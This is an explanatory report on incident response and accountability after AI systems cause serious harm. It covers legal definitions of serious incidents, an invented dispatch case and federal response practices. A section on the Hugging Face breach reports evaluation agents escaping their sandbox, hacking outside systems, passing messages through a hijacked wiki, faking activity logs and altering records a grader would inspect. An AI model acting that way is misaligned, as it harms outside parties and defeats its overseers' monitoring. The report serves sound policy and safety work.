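# Accountability and Incident Response After Serious Harm Caused by AI Systems

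## What happens after an AI system causes serious harm

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system contributes to actual harm, although statutes define the term differently. The harm may be a death, an injury, a large financial loss or the breakdown of a service that people depend on. A serious incident leads to two kinds of work. Incident response involves stopping the harm, finding its cause and getting the service running safely again. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, such as a court or a regulator. The two depend on each other, because a court can only judge what somebody has recorded. They can also conflict when, for example, an engineer trying to restore the system by morning wants to overwrite log files that a lawyer expecting a claim for damages wants to keep.

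What happens next depends largely on how the system reached the people it harmed. Many organisations buy their AI products from one company, which pays another for the underlying model, and each company knows about a different part of the system.

### The dispatch case and the parties in it

The dispatch case, an invented example, shows who these parties are. An ambulance service uses a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency. It bought the tool from a vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose AI model. An update to that model makes the tool rank some cardiac calls too low. Three people die over nine days before staff notice the problem. The new rankings look much like the old ones, and the case involves no attacker or crash.

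The company that built the general-purpose model is the developer. The vendor turned the model into a product and sells it. The ambulance service is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The human operator is the dispatcher, who sees the ranking and sends the crews. The developer, vendor and deployer form the supply chain.

The people who bear the harm are outside that chain. In this case they are three patients and, after their deaths, their families. They have no contract with the vendor or the developer, and unless someone tells them, they may never learn that software ranked the call. A regulator can demand information and order changes, and a case like this could interest several regulators, such as a health inspectorate and a medical device authority. A court decides who owes compensation and whether anyone has committed a crime. An insurer has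 promised to pay part of the cost, so it will want to know early what happened.

No single party has all the information about an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a synthesis of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, reports that developers have technical knowledge of the model that deployers lack, while deployers see effects in the world that developers never see. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically keep each from the other's data, and victims struggle to work out whom to approach. These points found support in a discussion, which is weaker evidence than measurement, but they closely fit the dispatch case. The developer knows that the model changed but may not know that an ambulance service relies on it, while the ambulance service knows that patients have died but may not know about the change.

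### The order of a response

Most of the vocabulary of incident response comes from computer security. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces guidance on the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) back to 1991. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that model in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually finish within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their model has six functions, of which three (govern, identify, protect) are ongoing preparation and three (detect, respond, recover) make up the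 response itself. Lessons feed back into all six as soon as anyone learns them.

When an AI system has hurt people, the full sequence is somewhat longer: detect, contain, preserve evidence, notify, investigate, repair, compensate, resume.

Detection takes up to nine days in the dispatch case because one late ambulance is ordinary in a busy service, and the pattern appears only when someone compares several calls. Nelson and colleagues separate noticing a problem from declaring an incident. Staff check what they have found against criteria that the organisation set beforehand, and the declaration then starts the rest of the plan.

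Containment means keeping the harm from spreading. The ambulance service could switch off the ranking and have dispatchers prioritize calls themselves. That protects the cardiac patients, though it might slow the response to everyone else. Someone needs the authority to make that choice, and Nelson and colleagues note that this authority may lie with senior leadership when the step is as drastic as shutting down a critical service.

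Staff also have to save the evidence before anyone repairs the tool, because a repair can overwrite it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides what investigators need into technical and organisational records. Technical records cover how people used the system, what it did, and any change in its task or permissions. Organisational records cover design changes after launch, the documented safeguards, and who approved what. In the dispatch case, the ambulance service holds some of these records, and the vendor and developer hold the rest.

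Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication: coordination among the responders, formal notice to affected people and regulators, public statements, and information sharing with other organisations, which is usually voluntary. Sharing information could matter a great deal here, because if other ambulance services use the same tool, their patients are still at risk.

An investigation then reconstructs the order of events and looks for what Nelson and colleagues call underlying or systemic root causes. Besides establishing that the update changed the rankings, an investigator would also want to know who tested the tool after the update and whether anyone at the ambulance service knew about it. Repair removes the causes the investigation finds. Compensation gives the families money or some other redress for their loss. Someone has to verify the repair before the tool ranks calls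 again, and Nelson and colleagues recommend that staff keep monitoring a restored system to make sure the fix was adequate.

Real responses do not follow this order. Containment usually starts while the cause is still unknown, and the families may still be waiting for compensation long after the tool is back in use. Some steps also conflict with each other. Nelson and colleagues warn that a more thorough investigation may be at odds with a quick return to normal operations. This conflict would be harder for an ambulance service to manage than for most organisations, because it cannot close for two weeks while experts read logs.

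### Where AI departs from the cybersecurity model

US agencies have begun to adapt this model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explicitly builds on the 2025 guidance. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices address control incidents, the federal term for cases in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies distinguish these from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, because the AI system is the source of a control incident.

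The dispatch case is neither a cybersecurity incident nor a loss of control. Nelson and colleagues use the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, and breaches of law or security policy. Nobody stole the call records or locked the dispatchers out. The tool did not escape control either. It ranked calls, as its owners wanted, but ranked some of them badly. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) covers such events by distinguishing more broadly between attacks on AI and harm from its misuse or malfunction. The paper's examples of malfunction include operational failures in high-stakes settings, which describes the dispatch case well.

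The distinction matters in practice because security teams look for an intruder, and much of their equipment is built to find one. Even Nelson lists only three roles that AI might play in an incident: a victim or target, a deceiver, and a force-multiplier, with the last two serving either an attacker or a defender. That list is reasonable for a talk about cybersecurity, but it doesn't cover a tool that is simply wrong about something, such as chest pain.

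Automated monitoring has limits even within computer services. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Because those incidents were service faults, the figure is only a loose guide to harm in an ambulance queue. Monitors would probably do worse there, because the damage happens in the street and the software may hold no record of it. Sidhu and colleagues similarly note that some incidents with diffuse effects come to light only if the affected people report them.

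Recovery also means something different for Nelson and colleagues, who use the term for restoring assets and operations. They tell organisations to notify outsiders whose data or systems an incident has affected, but none of their six functions covers payment to people who have suffered a loss. A company that has lost its own files mainly needs them back and can restore them from a backup. The three families have no comparable remedy, so compensation has to come from liability law, contracts and insurance.

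It is still unclear how much of the old guidance will survive. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked a NIST workshop of more than 400 people whether the existing guidance is sufficient. The agency's November summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of the cybersecurity guidelines as future work ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the federal term for advanced AI since autumn 2026). It also lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, which the parties in the dispatch case would need to know on the first day. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, bases its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) on the premise that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. In-Q-Tel offers the guidebook as a remedy, so it has some interest in that view.

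### Responsibility, accountability and liability

After the immediate danger has passed, people will ask who was responsible, but they will often mean different things by the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four meanings using a story, examined in a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role responsibility). He insisted that the storms were responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors thought him sane enough to be responsible for his actions (capacity responsibility), and the courts held him responsible for the deaths (liability responsibility).

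Four ideas need separate names when discussing AI incidents. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, which people, storms and software updates can all do. In the dispatch case, the model update has causal responsibility, and the dispatcher who sent crews in the order shown on the screen also has it in a limited sense.

Moral responsibility concerns blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person is morally responsible if she stands in the right relation to her actions and their consequences to be held accountable for them. The entry distinguishes this from causing an outcome and from having duties in a job. A dispatcher who had no reason to doubt the ranking may deserve no blame, even though the dispatcher helped to cause a death. Most people would judge a manager at the vendor very differently if that manager knew the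 update was coming and skipped the tests to save a week.

Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It often follows blame, but not always. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if nobody has proved that it was careless. A person may also behave badly and owe nothing, because no law covers the conduct or because the claimant cannot prove that it caused the harm.

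People often use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it more precisely as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an inspectorate, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a single superior. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, have no power to punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress.

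For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow. Without that possibility, he argues, an actor is merely providing information. Suppose the vendor in the dispatch case publishes a frank account of the failure on its website. This transparency may well be useful, but it is not yet accountability in Bovens's sense, because the vendor chose what to include and no particular body can question it. If the vendor had to defend the same account before a health inspectorate that could stop sales of the tool, the arrangement would meet every element of the definition.

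Accountability after an AI system causes serious harm is mostly retrospective. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says it involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and having the means to impose sanctions. A forum that cannot establish the facts will have difficulty with the later steps.

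Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and his account needs little adjustment to fit the ambulance service if the service is public, since it probably already answers to a ministry and to inspectors. The account is harder to apply to private companies further up the supply chain. The vendor owes its customer explanations under a contract. The developer may have no direct dealings with the ambulance service, and would then have to explain itself only if a regulator or a court has power over it, or if its contract with the vendor requires it.

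The dispatch case raises two difficulties that Bovens describes. The first is the problem of many eyes, in which an actor answers to several forums, each with its own standards. An inspectorate may ask whether the ambulance service managed its risks sensibly, while a court asks whether it broke a legal duty to one patient, and the two can reach different verdicts on the same nine days. The second is the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed what. Bovens had in mind committees and departments inside a single organisation, but the dispatch case involves three organisations and a model whose behaviour none of them fully predicted. This is why some philosophers argue that such harms can leave a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly be held responsible.

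## What counts as a serious AI incident

None of the forums that Bovens describes can question the vendor or the ambulance service until somebody recognises that an incident has taken place. In law, that recognition depends on the definition of a serious incident, which is one grave enough to trigger a duty to report under a particular law. The threshold varies between laws, and the three deaths in the dispatch case meet the European definition but not the Californian one.

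### The main definitions

The widest definitions come from bodies that collect incidents rather than regulate companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the harms covered as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts both alleged harms and near harms as incidents, so its editors can record a case long before anyone has proved what caused it.

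Statutes are narrower, because legal duties follow from the label. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

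On a strict reading, a power cut that engineers fix within a day would not qualify, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complains that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The rights category could in principle cover every discriminatory loan refusal, so the European Commission's draft guidance limits it to significant interference on a large scale. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, one of the guidance's examples is credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain places.

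California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and its term is "critical safety incident". The statute has four triggers:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
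- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, this harm must come from a single incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. An earlier version of the New York law used a different threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In all three states, only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has suffered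 harm.

The US federal term, "control incident", is defined in almost the opposite way. NIST, NSA and CISA don't require harm, so an agent's uninstructed actions can count whether or not they affect an outside party. The agencies exclude misuse. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, they treat the action as instructed. A "control near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Both terms also cover actions outside computing, such as an agent moving machinery or money without authority. The terms come from voluntary guidance, so an event that meets either definition creates no legal duty.

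| Definition | Harm only risked | Misuse by people | Harm that accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No (a "hazard" instead) | Included | Included, as a "series of events" |
| AI Incident Database | Included | Included | No explicit rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | No, with a partial exception for rights | Not excluded | No working rule |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Only deception of the developer | In part, such as theft of weights | Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident |
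| US federal control incident | Included | Excluded | No explicit rule |

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions on a case in which nobody died. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. No human had told them to. According to Simon (2026) in *The Crowd in the Machine*, roughly 1,200 agents found one another during the evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

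OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes early signs before the intrusion into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing, but the leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing. The intrusion followed within a week.

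Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

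The damage was real but limited. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Hugging Face's first disclosure described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI's August account describes somewhat worse damage, with agents running code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taking full control of one, and obtaining limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first announcement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

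An official of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office's position is plainly right for most of the statute, since nobody suffered bodily injury and the losses were far from catastrophic.

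Whether the incident met the deception trigger is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems to overstate the exclusion, which covers evaluations designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. They were less sure about the rest of the trigger. The facts public in July did not show whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task, and a breach that did so little damage is weak evidence that catastrophic risk has risen.

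Evidence of deception has grown since the hearing. In late August, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that they found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and Simon adds that some tried to alter records they expected a grader to inspect. Whether the incident also meets the test of catastrophic risk depends on whether one looks at the harm done or the ability shown. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It also asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has since sued the company over the breach.

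OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this breach reportable but may not cover future ones. Much depends on which model was involved. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and ties the relevant reporting duty to market access. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, stresses that Sol had already been released in Europe. By OpenAI's account, Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face. The boundary is oddly placed, because if only the prototype had been running, the case for a legal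 duty would have been much weaker, yet Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers continue to contest the Act's reach.

Even where the Act applies, someone still has to decide whether a few stolen datasets and credentials amount to serious harm to property. OpenAI's other decisions give little guidance. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company reported agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki to pass messages, although the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. It filed no formal report about another security incident, "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

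The breach is easier to classify under the broader definitions. It fits the federal definition of a control incident, which the agencies published three months later, and the AI Incident Database lists it as an incident. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor, attributes an actual compromise of infrastructure to the AI system's malfunction, which makes the event an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD does not treat such entries as its official view.

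### A stress test of the criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a set of reporting criteria would catch ten incidents. The researchers built the criteria themselves from AI law and from rules in fields such as public health and finance. Their framework sorts incidents by the international response they need. An incident is marked "escalate" if countries must coordinate, "alert" if sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

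An assessor applies the eight criteria in order, first asking whether AI was a causal factor (1) and whether an exclusion, such as one for military use, applies (2). Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control all lead to immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed (3). Otherwise, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, treats the group as one (4). The assessor then classifies the harm and scores its severity from one to five (5), before asking whether containment needs several countries (6), whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others (7), and whether a narrowly averted incident has exposed a weakness that exists elsewhere (8).

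| Incident | Result | Main reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Met an immediate trigger |
| Non-consensual sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
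| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border and irreversible |
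| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border and irreversible |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents, based on the cases the framework handled badly and on existing laws.

Requiring confirmed harm can delay the response to risks that call for earlier action. A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. SB 53's trigger for weight theft depends on resulting harm, which includes property damage as Gomez and colleagues quote it, but only death and bodily injury in the version in Sidhu and colleagues. By contrast, the World Health Organization's regulations require notification of even a single case of smallpox. The framework treats loss of developer control the same way,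 so it would presumably have required immediate escalation of the Hugging Face breach.

Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might score two or three on the severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the millions of images together at four or five. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance address this problem by requiring firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

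Some thresholds are legally valid but impossible to test in practice. To report an infringement of fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what violates each one, and find signs of violations in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but leave out moderate harm, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The EU's financial rules fall between these two approaches, with several measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and a loss of €100,000.

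Harm that has no beginning or end is the hardest to classify as an incident. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. There is no single event to report. If the mere presence of harm triggers a report, reports will be constant and soon become meaningless, but if it doesn't, the regulator will never be told about one of the largest risks.

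They propose monitoring such harm against a set tolerance, much as banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a preset limit. For chatbots, developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then decide which changes are reportable, such as a spike above the usual level or a sustained rise. This suits the ChatGPT figure, which is a count of people who show signs of risk, not of those the chatbot made worse. A change in the rate after a new model comes out would be more informative. The weakness is that if the first measurements already include a great deal of harm, that harm will become part of the baseline and count as normal. Developers own most of the data needed to check this.

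The stress test is modest evidence because it covered only ten incidents, and other assessors could have judged them differently, especially on severity. Neither the Grok case nor the chatbot case reached level four in any single category of harm on the scale's own descriptors, yet both passed the severity gate after grouping. That result depends on a judgement about how to add up different harms, and the scale has no rule for doing so.

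### When the dispatch case becomes serious

Under Article 3(49), the dispatch case becomes a serious incident once one person dies, if the low ranking contributed to the death, even indirectly. The Act also lists tools that prioritize emergency calls among its high-risk systems. A recent set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the main requirements for those systems, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

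On the day of the first death, however, nobody could know this, because some cardiac patients die even when the ambulance comes quickly. Gomez and colleagues found the same problem with deepfakes and chatbots, where no one can tell from a single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI. In the dispatch case, staff can't tell until a pattern appears, and perhaps not until someone runs the same calls through the earlier model. So the serious incident exists from the first death, but staff can recognise it only later. Because they are otherwise likely to record each death separately, an ambulance service needs an internal rule that helps them recognise the incident sooner, such as treating several unexplained delays after a software update as one suspected incident.

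Some patients whose calls the tool ranked too low will have survived. The AI Incident Database could record those calls as near harms, while the EU definition leaves them out. Reports of these calls may be the most useful, because one could have arrived before anybody died.

The number of incidents is also unclear. Sidhu and colleagues list two questions among those still unsolved, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count harm spread across separate deployments of the same model. If 20 ambulance services use the tool and each loses three patients, the total passes 50. Even then, SB 53 would probably not apply. Its catastrophic risks involve things like help with weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that evades human control, and a tool that misjudges chest pain does none of these. The case is also not a control incident under the federal definition.

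### How wide the definition should be

Arnold and Llerena argue for wider reporting triggers that would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and cyberattack, and failures of safety or security, all before harm occurs. Reporting laws exist to give officials information they lack, but under SB 53's deception trigger, a company must determine whether its model deceived it, and whether catastrophic risk has grown, before it has any duty to report. Often only an investigation could answer those questions. And if a law covers little besides mass casualties, officials will mostly receive reports of events already in the news.

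Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, the developer is almost the only party that can see the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them. US law largely lets the company decide whether to report. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

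The objection to wide definitions is that they would flood regulators with reports. It has some force, because AI systems misbehave in small ways all the time. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a duty to report unexpected behaviour could produce a filing for every attempt. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. Heavy reporting would also reduce safety if it took engineers away from containing an incident.

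Arnold and Llerena propose making most reports easy to file. A company could send a simple notice during an incident and the details afterwards, or cover less urgent events in periodic reports. The law could allow it to anonymise and combine these periodic reports. Heavier disclosure duties would still have narrow triggers. This addresses the burden on companies better than the burden on governments, since officials still have to read the notices. Arnold and Llerena accept that agencies will need more staff and expertise.

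AI reporting laws are too new to show how many extra reports a wider definition would produce. So far the greater worry in California is too few reports. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A wider definition would have made SB 53 cover the Hugging Face breach. It would have helped less in the German wiki case, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and outside researchers, rather than OpenAI's own monitoring, caught the agents there.

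## How an organisation stops the harm and recovers

After someone notices a problem, the harm can continue until a person with the authority to act learns of it. Suppose that, in the dispatch case, a night dispatcher finds a man with crushing chest pain near the bottom of the queue and remembers a similar call from the previous shift. She can move his call up herself, but she probably can't switch off the ranking for the whole service. While she looks for someone who can, the tool keeps ranking other people's calls.

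### Who holds which decision

Any company whose system could hurt people needs to decide in advance who declares an incident, who may switch the system off, who speaks to the victims, and when to tell the board. Companies divide these responsibilities differently.

Junior staff, such as the shift manager, should have the power to declare an incident. A false alarm takes up a few hours of some employees' time, whereas each day lost in the dispatch case put more cardiac patients at risk. The product's manager is a poor choice because a declaration reflects badly on the product. Written criteria make the decision easier for a junior person to defend, and NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. The agencies also list severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now companies largely have to devise their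 own scales.

Switching a system off is harder to delegate, since doing so can also cause harm. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the three agencies want companies to write "shut down policies" on when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives who have been informed of the risks to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is sensible for restarting, but it could delay a pause if staff take it to mean that only an executive may stop the system. Executives may be unavailable at night, and they may also have the most to lose from an outage. An ambulance service could let the shift manager suspend the ranking at once and require an executive to confirm or reverse that decision within an hour.

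Lawyers and press officers often want to control what a company tells victims because they fear an early statement will turn out to be wrong or look like an admission of fault. They should check the statement, but victims' families also need one named person who knows the facts and can answer questions. In the dispatch case, that person should come from the ambulance service, the only organisation in the supply chain that has dealt with the families. The service will need information from the vendor and the developer to give useful answers.

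The board's job is to question the executives who run the response, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense. It can't do this if those executives choose when to tell it about an incident. Organisations can avoid this problem by setting an escalation threshold, a condition agreed in advance that moves an incident to a higher level of response. For an ambulance service, reasonable thresholds for telling the board would include a death that staff suspect the tool contributed to, a shutdown of the tool, or a formal notice to a regulator.

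### The ten federal practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 set out what a company should have in place around these decisions. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers of such agents may use them too. They followed a summer in which, as Johnson reports, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the ten practices by stage:

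| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour. 4. Test the monitoring systems and keep them secure. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit unwanted activity and stop it. |
| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce containment before restarting agents. |
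| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Inform the public. |

To prepare for incidents, the agencies tell companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. A company that accepts this has to treat an escape as foreseeable and plan for it. The agencies therefore ask for a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and for instructions that tell each agent the limits of its task. They also recommend drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established incident response firms. The concern about capacity is reasonable, although METR and Redwood found the faked activity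 logs in the Hugging Face case.

Detection depends on who or what reads the logs. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there was so much data. According to Johnson, the guidance specifically warns against relying on AI systems alone. People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so a company has to decide which alerts go to a person and who handles them at weekends.

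The agencies' numbered practices for the response stage put preserving evidence before shutting the system down. That order suits a test environment, where spending a few minutes copying logs may do no harm. It would be wrong for the ambulance service if copying the logs meant leaving the ranking on. However, the agencies also tell organisations to consult all the practices continuously, which allows them to do both at once. A company can also avoid most of the conflict by storing logs in advance where a shutdown won't affect them.

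Reporting serves government bodies, others who can learn from the incident, and affected parties, and each needs something different. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, makes a similar distinction in its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society for learning. Affected parties, such as the Philadelphia police or a family in the dispatch case, mostly need neither of these. They would want to know what the system did to them and whether it could happen again.

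Another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, has a framework called *AI Incident Response* (2026). Like the federal practices, it builds on NIST's 2025 cybersecurity guidance, and it covers team training, communication with regulators and sharing information with the wider community. The most useful difference is that it treats the responsibilities of AI providers and their customers separately. The federal practices centre on one organisation that trains or tests an agent and can stop it. The ambulance service can't stop the model it relies on, so the Coalition's framework fits its position better. Neither document settles how providers and customers should divide responsibilities, which NIST has left for future work.

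### Containment options and their costs

A company that has declared an incident usually has a choice between several ways of containing it.

| Option | In the dispatch case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | Hide the ranking for cardiac calls and keep it for the rest | Leaves people at risk if staff have misjudged which calls the fault affects |
| Limit users | Let only senior dispatchers see the ranking | Overloads those staff, who may also miss the errors |
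| Return to an earlier model version | Run the tool on the model from before the update | Brings back old faults, and the old version may not be available |
| Shut down | Have dispatchers rank every call themselves | Slows the response to everyone, especially if staff are out of practice |

The narrow options are less disruptive, but they require knowing what is wrong. On the first day, the ambulance service knows about a few cardiac calls and can't rule out that the tool also misjudges strokes. When the possible harm is death, it makes sense to start with a wide measure and narrow it as facts come in. If the faulty tool only drafted staff newsletters, it would make sense to start with a narrow measure and widen it if needed.

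Saul (2026), who heads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to build a containment decision tree for an AI system before anything goes wrong. It should show what they can isolate without breaking the live service, and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends documenting how the system fails, including what a gradual decline looks like. Organisations can easily overlook the consequences of doing nothing, because the effects of a shutdown are visible at once and draw complaints. In the dispatch case, three people died over nine days. If the update caused all three deaths, leaving it in place would lead to about one more death every three days. To compare that with the risk of a shutdown, the service would need to know how much slower its dispatchers are without the tool, which it can measure by switching the tool off on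 a quiet night.

### Released weights and supplier updates

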